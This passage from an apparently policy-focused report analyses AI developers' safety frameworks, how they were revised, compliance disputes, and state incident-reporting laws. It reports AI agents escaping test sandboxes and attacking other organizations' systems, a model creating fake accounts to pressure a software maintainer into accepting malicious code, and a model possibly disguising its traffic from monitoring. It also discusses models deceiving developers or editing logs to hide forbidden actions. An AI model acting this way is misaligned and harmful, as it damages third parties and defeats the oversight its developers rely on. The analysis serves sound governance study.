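The scores suggest that these gaps reflect partly immature science and partly a reluctance to commit. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every question about analysing risk would have scored only 39 percent on that part, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet. On governance, which includes audits, risk officers and board oversight, a framework combined in the same way would have scored 75 percent, while the median company scored 20 percent. Most companies hadn't written down these governance practices, although they could copy them from each other or from banks. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, which scientific uncertainty doesn't explain.

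The percentages measure whether a framework described a process, not how good the process was, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. The researchers also called their standard aspirational. A framework can score zero for its plans to discover unknown risks and still comply with California's law, because none of the law's ten required topics includes such plans.

A newer set of grades, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers companies' wider safety practices as well as their frameworks. Anthropic again came first. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Mistral came last although it had signed the EU's Code of Practice.

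### Does publicity make up for vagueness?

Supporters of disclosure reply that even a vague framework is public. Rivals can advertise stronger commitments, and customers, staff and job applicants can ask the company why it hasn't matched them. Legislators can cite the vague framework when they propose a stricter law.

Once one company commits to a yearly outside audit, as G42 did, comparison also makes it harder for others to use the common excuse that such audits are impractical. The SaferAI researchers made this argument for their scoring, and cited research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Anthropic has given a related reason for publishing safety goals, describing its public Frontier Safety Roadmap as a "forcing function" to help its departments coordinate on work they might otherwise put off.

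Public pressure may have worked on Meta, which rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index and, by Zhu's count, made 57 new commitments in its 2026 framework. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the same index, so poor publicity doesn't make every company improve. These changes also don't show that the ratings influenced either company.

On at least one criterion, the frequency of testing, the two highest-scoring companies dropped clauses that we would expect others to copy if publicity worked strongly. The SaferAI researchers gave their two highest scores on this criterion to Anthropic and Naver. Anthropic had promised a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of further improvements. Naver aimed for quarterly evaluations, or earlier ones if performance increased sixfold. Both companies dropped these triggers in their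 next major revisions. Anthropic replaced its trigger with risk reports every three to six months, which made the schedule stricter but removed the link to a model's growing abilities.

### How companies have revised their frameworks

Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments across 12 revisions. Leaving aside wholly new commitments, 230 of the 306 material changes, or 75 percent, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place or another document. Zhu's counts for seven of these revisions vary a lot between companies:

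| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Zhu counted dropping a promise to pause training the same as making a meeting less frequent. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another, but leaving those cases out still gives 70 percent. Claude models did the initial coding and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. However, the direction of change was the same when different models repeated the work on a sample.

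OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar provision, and Google DeepMind later added one that lets it consider how much risk its model adds beyond what rivals have already created. The case for such clauses is that holding back may achieve little once a reckless competitor has released an equally dangerous model. The objection is that they make each company's standard depend on its least careful rival, so if one company lowers its safeguards, the others can follow without breaking their commitments.

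These clauses also change what an enforcer would have to prove. A developer that released a system with reduced safeguards would still comply with its framework if the condition about a competitor was met. The attorney general could check whether a rival had released such a system and whether its safeguards were weaker, but the case could then become a dispute about the rival's conduct instead of the developer's.

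The same revision strengthened OpenAI's framework in some respects. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, found the new version clearer about how tests connect to safeguards and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company, though still "totally inadequate". But OpenAI also replaced its earlier commitment to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models with a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation. It did not list this change among the 12 items in its changelog.

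Anthropic made the most significant change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promises to hold back a highly capable model as needed only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes that its lead is significant. The new version also dropped a commitment to delete a model's weights in some circumstances.

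Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the firmer promises with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of public goals, and regular risk reports with provisions for external review. Anthropic said it wanted unilateral commitments that were difficult but achievable in current conditions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises people had relied on in important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

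The new policy is easier to enforce in one respect. A missing risk report is simple to prove, whereas a company could dispute for months whether its safeguards were adequate to avoid a pause. Anthropic also strengthened the policy in April 2026 by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board of directors, the power to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. But under the new policy, a company can publish every report on time and still release a model that the old policy would have stopped.

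Zhu's dates give only limited support to the idea that legal liability caused this weakening. Weakenings made up 78 percent of the traced changes in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 72 percent in later revisions. Companies may have anticipated the law, and a dozen revisions are too few to settle the question. But they were already loosening their commitments before California could penalize them for breaking any, so competition and second thoughts about early promises probably explain much of the weakening.

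### OpenAI's newer safeguards

OpenAI has recently added safeguards as well. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test, and it began preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which required stronger safeguards. Even a loosely worded framework can affect a major release when the company applies it.

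In September OpenAI argued that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such cases an "aspirational north star" and said the company was working on a framework to codify the practice.

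By November OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety cases and a review each time a model moves from research to staff use, and from there to public release. OpenAI's frontier training runs no longer have live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

A regulator could test a detail like the 35-second figure. But SB 53's duty to comply covers only a company's framework, which may not include the current practices described on its website. If OpenAI wrote the reviews and the time limit into its framework, skipping a review could be a violation. Otherwise, OpenAI could abandon them without breaking that duty, and would only have to avoid misleading the public about whether they were still in place.

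### What the law requires when a framework changes

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a changed framework and a justification within 30 days only if the change is a "material modification", which the statute doesn't define. No official has to approve the change or the justification. According to Zhu, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

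The company that promised to block 99 percent of dangerous requests might find that its next model blocks only 94 percent. If it lowers its requirement to 90 percent on Monday and releases the model on Tuesday, a literal reading of SB 53 gives it about four weeks to publish the new clause and its reasons. The attorney general might respond that the published version remains binding until the company replaces it, since the law requires a developer both to publish its framework and to comply with it. The statute doesn't clearly resolve this. The company would face little legal risk if it waited to release the model until the new version was online.

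The company's justification for a change is a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, so the ban on materially false or misleading statements should apply. If the company claimed that new evidence supported the 90 percent figure when it had only wanted to meet a launch date, it could face a penalty for the explanation even though the change itself was legal. Revising the framework also shouldn't excuse an earlier breach.

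Readers may not notice when a company changes its framework. Zhu compared each revision with the company's own account of it and found that 64 percent of material changes could not be identified from that account. The figure falls to 30 percent if a change counts as identified when the company mentions the general type of commitment affected. By the stricter measure, companies failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings, but this difference nearly disappeared under the looser measure. When Google DeepMind removed "e.g. 2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research, its announcement described its definitions as "sharpened". Zhu found no account of xAI's June 2026 revision, although California's duty to justify material changes was already in force.

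Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Publishing a redline, a copy with every edit marked, would meet most of this need with almost no effort. Anthropic has published redlines for most of its revisions since May 2025, but not for the February 2026 revision that removed its pause commitment.

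## Have developers done what their published frameworks say?

Watchdog groups have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking promises in their safety frameworks. As of 5 December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on any of them. Some accusations are easy to check because the company published both the promise and the evidence against itself. Others depend on how to read an unclear clause, or on tests that only the company has seen.

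### The enforcement record

By that date there also appears to have been no public lawsuit seeking SB 53's own penalties, and no public fine or finding against a developer under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission has only been able to fine these developers since August. The Commission or California's attorney general could be investigating privately. In February, a representative of the attorney general would neither confirm nor deny investigating an alleged breach by OpenAI, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

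The closest thing to an SB 53 case is a lawsuit under older laws. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). At about the same time, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

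California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Some of the allegations still resemble breaches of SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

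The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones, so the state can base a claim on a breach of another statute. A court could therefore consider SB 53 in this case, but it could also rule against OpenAI without deciding whether the company followed its framework. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

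Bonta may have used the older laws for practical reasons. He wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the dangerous testing, but SB 53's enforcement clause (section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code) provides only for a fine. A state emergency-services official had also told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The remark was about the duty to report incidents, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI followed its framework.

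Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, even an official with subpoena powers has had few internal records to compare with the company's promises. Watchdog groups cannot issue subpoenas, and most of their accusations concern what they can see in published documents.

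### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which meant it might help someone cause significant harm through cyberattacks.

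For models with High cybersecurity risk, the framework also called for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that the model's classification triggered this requirement, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability.

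If the Midas Project's reading is right, the High classification was enough to trigger the requirement, and the only other question is whether OpenAI had the safeguards in place. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which the Midas Project itself published, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

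If OpenAI's reading is right, someone still has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this and was relying on substitute measures while it developed better tests. The Midas Project replied that the company couldn't rule the ability out, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But leading a benchmark doesn't show that a model has reached a particular level of autonomy, and the published accounts give no agreed level to compare it with.

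Several outside readers agreed with the Midas Project's reading of the clause. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. All three are active in AI safety debates, and no neutral body has examined the question.

OpenAI's position seems weak as a matter of good practice. The company wrote the clause and knew before the release that the wording could be read in two ways. SB 53 allowed it to amend the framework and publish its reasons, but it instead explained its reading in a document about one model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

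The legal position is less clear. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI. But a safety framework isn't a contract, and a judge might hesitate to fine a company for following a reasonable reading of an unclear rule. OpenAI also published its interpretation on the day of the release, which would make it harder to argue that the company had misled anyone.

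It can also be unclear whether a cautious classification triggers a framework's duties. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but that it was treating the model as High anyway and "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI might therefore argue that the framework's strictest duties depend on the model's actual capabilities, and that a cautious label doesn't trigger them. A court that rejected this argument would give companies a reason to avoid cautious labels, while one that accepted it would let them advertise their caution without taking on the accompanying duties.

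No outcome of the dispute appears to be public. Gallagher notes that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model goes on sale. GPT-5.3-Codex was already available to customers when this one began.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next accusations were simpler. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier would require specific safeguards.

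OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the system cards for these models mention no tiers and have no sections corresponding to the four categories. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations. This answer is reasonable for cyber offence, which has its own scale in the older framework and for which OpenAI had placed Astra at the highest level, but poor for loss of control, which the older framework doesn't assess as a category, according to the Midas Project.

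OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. It could then say it had followed its framework, unless it had also promised there to publish them. But if OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control of Astra, SB 53 required it to summarize that assessment in the system card or another transparency report. If it didn't assess that risk, it broke its promise to assess each model.

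This case is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because an enforcer could prove much of it from public documents and would not have to interpret "autonomy" to show that a tier is missing. The maximum fine would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per model, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier.

### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold?

Outsiders can spot a missing tier, but they usually can't tell whether a company has put a model in the right one. The Hugging Face attack gave them an unusual chance to try. In July 2026, Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI models involved seemed to have met the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Calvin pointed out that the framework requires specific safeguards at that level before development can continue, and asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation.

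OpenAI's training pause in August and its later classification of Astra as Critical suggest that it took the threshold seriously. Whether it acted in time depends on when a model first had the relevant abilities and what the company did between then and the pause, which only internal test results and records could show. An attack on another company's servers is strong evidence of what a model can do, but a framework that relies on outsiders discovering a model's abilities through such an attack has already failed to prevent the harm.

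The people who classify a model also know how the classification will affect their company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under that policy, an unfavourable classification could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

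Karnofsky's account is valuable because he supported such policies and worked on one. It also suggests that the clearest promises may be the hardest to apply honestly. A firm rule to pause at a given capability is easy to enforce once everyone agrees that the model has that capability, but until then the company has a strong reason to find that the model falls just short.

### Google and xAI

Google's disputed update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, shows that a company can carry out a safety evaluation and still leave the public with the wrong document. The new version, released on 12 February 2026, scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

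When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also run further safety tests and confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which describes the model and its testing. Gallagher took the card to suggest that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along.

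If that is right, people used a new frontier model for seven days while Google referred them to an evaluation of the previous model. Google may still have kept its promise to evaluate the update, since it says it did extra tests. The missing transparency report would be a more serious problem, if the model was large enough for SB 53 to require one.

The jump in scores doesn't show which model Google was using, because some of it may have come from the reasoning mode, which can raise a score by using more computing power on each answer. Still, Google's framework refers to any material increase in performance, whatever the cause. A rise of more than 50 percentage points on a reasoning test looks material on any ordinary reading, although a single benchmark may be weak evidence of dangerous abilities.

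xAI's clearest breach came before SB 53 took effect. In February 2025, the deadline it had accepted in Seoul, the company published only a draft framework consisting largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed six months later and included the 50 percent limit on dishonesty in the MASK test.

One week after publishing the threshold, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objected that the danger of losing control may be greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. Also, if xAI wanted to exempt coding models, it could have written the exemption into the rule.

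xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. The limit may have influenced xAI's training, its testing or its decision to release the model, but the score could also be a coincidence. xAI dropped the numerical limit in June 2026, so the same comparison would no longer reveal a breach.

If xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1 in 2026 with the old rule still in place, California would have had a much easier case than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general could have relied on the rule and xAI's own test result, if the model was large enough for SB 53 to cover. It may not have been, because companies often build fast coding models to be smaller and cheaper than their main ones.

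### How representative are these cases?

These cases don't show how often developers keep their promises. The Midas Project looks for violations and publicises them, and journalists have little reason to report that a company ran a test it had promised to run. Most of the accusations concern OpenAI, which may break more promises than its competitors but also releases models often and has published detailed commitments that others can check. A company with a vague framework would attract fewer accusations even if it behaved worse.

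Broader studies mostly measure what companies disclose or promise, so a company could do well in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the SaferAI scores and Zhu's comparison of revisions and still skip a test it had promised. Gallagher notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

A proper study of compliance would list each specific promise in a framework and record, for every new model, whether the company kept it, broke it or left outsiders unable to tell. Many promises would probably fall into the last group, because outsiders can easily check whether a company published something but usually can't check promises about internal security or decisions by senior staff. Illinois's audits should produce some of this evidence from 2028, because the auditors will see documents that the public can't.

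But a high rate of compliance could mean either that companies behave carefully or that they promise little. Gallagher argues that Anthropic designed its Frontier Compliance Framework to be easy to follow, and so expects that the company would pass an audit of it. The Midas Project complains that the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

### Has SB 53 changed what developers do?

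The law has clearly led Anthropic and OpenAI to write compliance documents, but there is less evidence that these documents have changed how the companies test or release models. The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own document in three successive releases.

Not every improvement since January 2026 should be credited to SB 53. Suppose a company published its model cards a month late throughout 2025 and on time throughout 2026. SB 53 might explain the change, but so might criticism of the earlier delays or demands from business customers. The company's models may also have become more dangerous, giving it more to test and explain. And the EU's duties had applied since August 2025. They require companies to publish little, but a company that has already written a report for a regulator can publish a version of it with little extra work.

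The same caution applies to apparent declines in compliance, because watchdog groups have had more reason to look for broken promises since SB 53 made some of them illegal. A rise in accusations may mean that companies are behaving worse or that more people are checking.

Researchers could use the difference between the Californian and European thresholds to help separate these explanations. If a company stopped being late with models above 10²⁶ training operations but not with those between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, SB 53 would be a likely cause, because the European rules presumptively cover both groups. If it stopped being late with both, European law or general pressure would be more plausible. Researchers would first need the companies' unpublished computing figures.

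A lack of visible improvement wouldn't prove that the law had failed either. If competition has increasingly pushed companies towards secrecy, as Anthropic feared, a company that kept publishing at the same rate might have published less without the law.

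## Which safety incidents must be reported, and to whom?

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the three statutes define in nearly identical words. Most of the definition covers only events that have already hurt someone. If a thief copies a model's weights, or a model breaks into another company's computers, the developer may not have to report it.

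### The four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) list the same four kinds of incident, and Illinois copied the list. Each must involve a frontier model:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
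2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The injury requirement matters most for stolen weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model that could help build weapons, the developer would not have to report the theft until the copy contributed to an injury. Even then, the developer might not know its model was involved, because the thief would be running the copy on other machines.

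Developers must report a loss of control that injures even one person, but not one that only damages property. Suppose an AI agent ignores its instructions and deletes a hospital's records. The developer has to report this if a patient is hurt as a result, but probably not if the hospital only loses the records. None of the statutes defines "loss of control".

It is unclear whether a catastrophic risk has materialized if the harm is below the statutory threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. If a model gave expert help with a chemical attack that injured eight people, the attorney general could argue that the risk had materialized with fewer victims than feared. The developer could reply that a risk of mass casualties materializes only when there are mass casualties. The attack wouldn't qualify as a loss-of-control incident either, since the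 model did what the attacker asked.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, but it has several conditions. A model meets most of them if, during ordinary coding work, it edits its own activity logs to hide a forbidden action from its developer. The developer must then make the first judgement about whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and the statutes don't explain how to measure that.

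An earlier draft of SB 53 covered more incidents. According to *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. It also covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and deception of the developer even if the deception did not increase risk. By September, amendments meant to address opponents' concerns had limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to the committee.

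Part of the broader wording remains in SB 53's whistleblower chapter, where the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property damage. But the definition there determines which employees the law protects, so it doesn't require a company to report such a theft.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company that has signed the safety chapter must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the model's weights, within five days.

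### Deadlines and recipients

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York gives them 72 hours to report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly also adopted a 72-hour deadline, but with only the reasonable-belief test, and requires developers to notify both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

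These starting points can matter more than the number of days. Suppose engineers learn enough on 3 March to believe that an incident has occurred, but a company committee doesn't formally agree until 20 March. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by 6 March. California's SB 53 doesn't define "discovered", so the deadline there could be 18 March if the engineers discovered the incident, or 4 April if discovery means the committee's decision.

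All three states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that telling the police does not replace New York's 72-hour report.

The emergency rule applies only to a *critical safety incident*, and most incidents become critical only once someone has been hurt. Read literally, then, the rule would not require a developer to warn anyone that a thief had stolen its weights and was about to use them in an attack. A responsible company would surely call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

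The report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. On the states' reporting forms, the developer also indicates whether the incident involved internal use. It doesn't have to attach logs, explain the cause or describe what it has fixed. It may file an amended report if it learns more, but no statute requires one. California's office must review each report, though SB 53 gives it no express power to demand further records. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to fill some of these gaps.

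Members of the public can also submit reports. The offices must give them a way to do this, but can choose whether to review their reports.

A deadline that runs from discovery also does little about incidents that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. Even if the January case had met California's definition, the 15-day deadline would have started running about seven months after the event.

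Anthropic found the case by searching its past records for incidents. SB 53 doesn't require such searches unless a company has committed to them in its own framework.

### What the public learns

All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests. California's legislature reasoned that the details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This concern is sensible when a report describes a security flaw the company hasn't fixed yet, but the exemption has no end date, so it also covers flaws that were fixed years ago.

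Officials can share the reports within government. California officials can send them to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. In New York, the office that receives a report must consider passing it to the attorney general but doesn't have to, so the attorney general may never see it, despite being the only official who can sue a developer there for an inadequate report. Illinois avoids this problem by sending every report to its attorney general from the start.

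The public gets a yearly summary with names removed and figures combined. California's emergency office must produce these summaries from 1 January 2027, New York's office from 2028 and Illinois's agency by January 2029. The New York and Illinois summaries must also include any changes to the law that the agency recommends.

A summary that is both anonymous and useful may be hard to write because so few companies train frontier models. If California received one report in a year, about a model deceiving its developer, almost any detail could identify the company. A summary listing no incidents would also be hard to interpret. It might mean that nothing serious had happened, that companies had missed serious incidents, or that they had judged that no event met the definition.

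### Two incidents of 2026

People have so far learned more from voluntary disclosures, two of which show how California's definition works in practice. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but their definitions would give the same results.

The first incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July, AISI was testing the hacking skills of several models in a simulated network. The testers had given them real internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs.

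Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported no real-world harm.

The other incident happened at OpenAI in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described it in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

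| Element of the definition | AISI test, July | OpenAI research model, September |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model (over 10²⁶ operations) | Not public | Not public |
| Theft or alteration of weights, with injury | Not met | No injury known |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Not met | No harm known |
| Loss of control, with injury | Control arguably lost; no injury | Control arguably lost; no injury known |
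| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls | Apparently not met; the known target was a software maintainer | Unknown |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception | Probably met | Unknown |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Unknown |

The July incident involved a lot of deception but probably falls outside the definition. The statute counts only deception "against the frontier developer", and the fake accounts were aimed at the maintainer of a software project. AISI ran the test, so the controls that failed were largely AISI's. If Mythos 5 had also hidden its behaviour from Anthropic's own monitoring, Anthropic would have had to report the incident, provided the model was large enough for the law to cover and the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

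The exception for evaluations would probably not have excused Anthropic, because it applies to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and AISI was measuring whether models could solve a hacking exercise. A company might still argue that a test doesn't show how a model behaves in real use, particularly if the model thought its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt this. When the researchers recreated the test, the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

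Whether the September incident must be reported depends on how the model got online. If it used a connection someone had left open by mistake, and didn't try to hide this, it deceived nobody and the incident is not reportable. If it disguised its traffic so that OpenAI's monitoring would miss it, the deception category could apply. OpenAI would then have to consider whether it had designed the exercise to provoke such behaviour, and how much the episode raised catastrophic risk. The length of the pause suggests the company took the incident seriously, but a pause isn't part of the legal test.

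SB 53's reporting duty covers internal use, so it can apply to research models that haven't been released. However, the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a model that misbehaves halfway through training may not have reached that figure yet. Under a literal reading, the developer would not have to report the incident, even if the finished model was certain to qualify.

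### Should near misses count?

The definition fits both incidents badly because neither is known to have injured anyone. The three statutes leave out most near misses, the term in safety work for events that could have caused serious harm but didn't.

In SB 53's findings, the legislature wrote that timely reporting keeps authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks" and lets them respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. But an office that mostly hears about injuries will learn of emerging risks late. Even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be reportable only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic harm, or involved deceiving OpenAI itself in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

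Reports of near misses can also help other developers. All four of Anthropic's cybersecurity cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An office that received a report after the first discovery could have warned any other developers using that partner. Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in other providers' models, so a report about one company's model may reveal a problem that other companies' models share.

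The main argument against a broad definition is that it would produce too many reports. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity. If the law had required a report for every suspicious sign, the state would have received millions of reports from one company, and a small office could easily have missed those four incidents.

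Broad reporting duties can also make developers less candid. None of the three statutes gives a developer immunity for what its report reveals, so the attorney general could use an honest account of a near miss as evidence that the company had broken its framework. A cautious lawyer might advise engineers to write less down, or to stop searching old transcripts. Keeping the reports from the public reduces embarrassment but doesn't remove this risk, because the attorney general may still read them.

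These objections are weaker against a definition that adds only a few specific events. A duty to report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems would have covered Anthropic's four cases and produced four reports. Requiring companies to report thefts of model weights that injure no one would probably add very few more. Lawmakers could reduce the threat to candour by ensuring that a prompt and complete report can't be used to penalize the company for the event it describes, while keeping the penalty for hiding an event.

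Restoring SB 53's earlier wording would have achieved less. The July 2025 draft would have required developers to report a theft of model weights, and perhaps the Hugging Face attack if it damaged property. It would not have covered the AISI test, because the known deception was aimed at someone other than the developer and caused no harm.

California has one other source of information about near misses, developers' confidential summaries of how they assessed the risks of using their models internally. If OpenAI assessed those risks after the September incident, its next summary should cover the assessment but need not describe the incident that prompted it.

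### Cruise and the incomplete report

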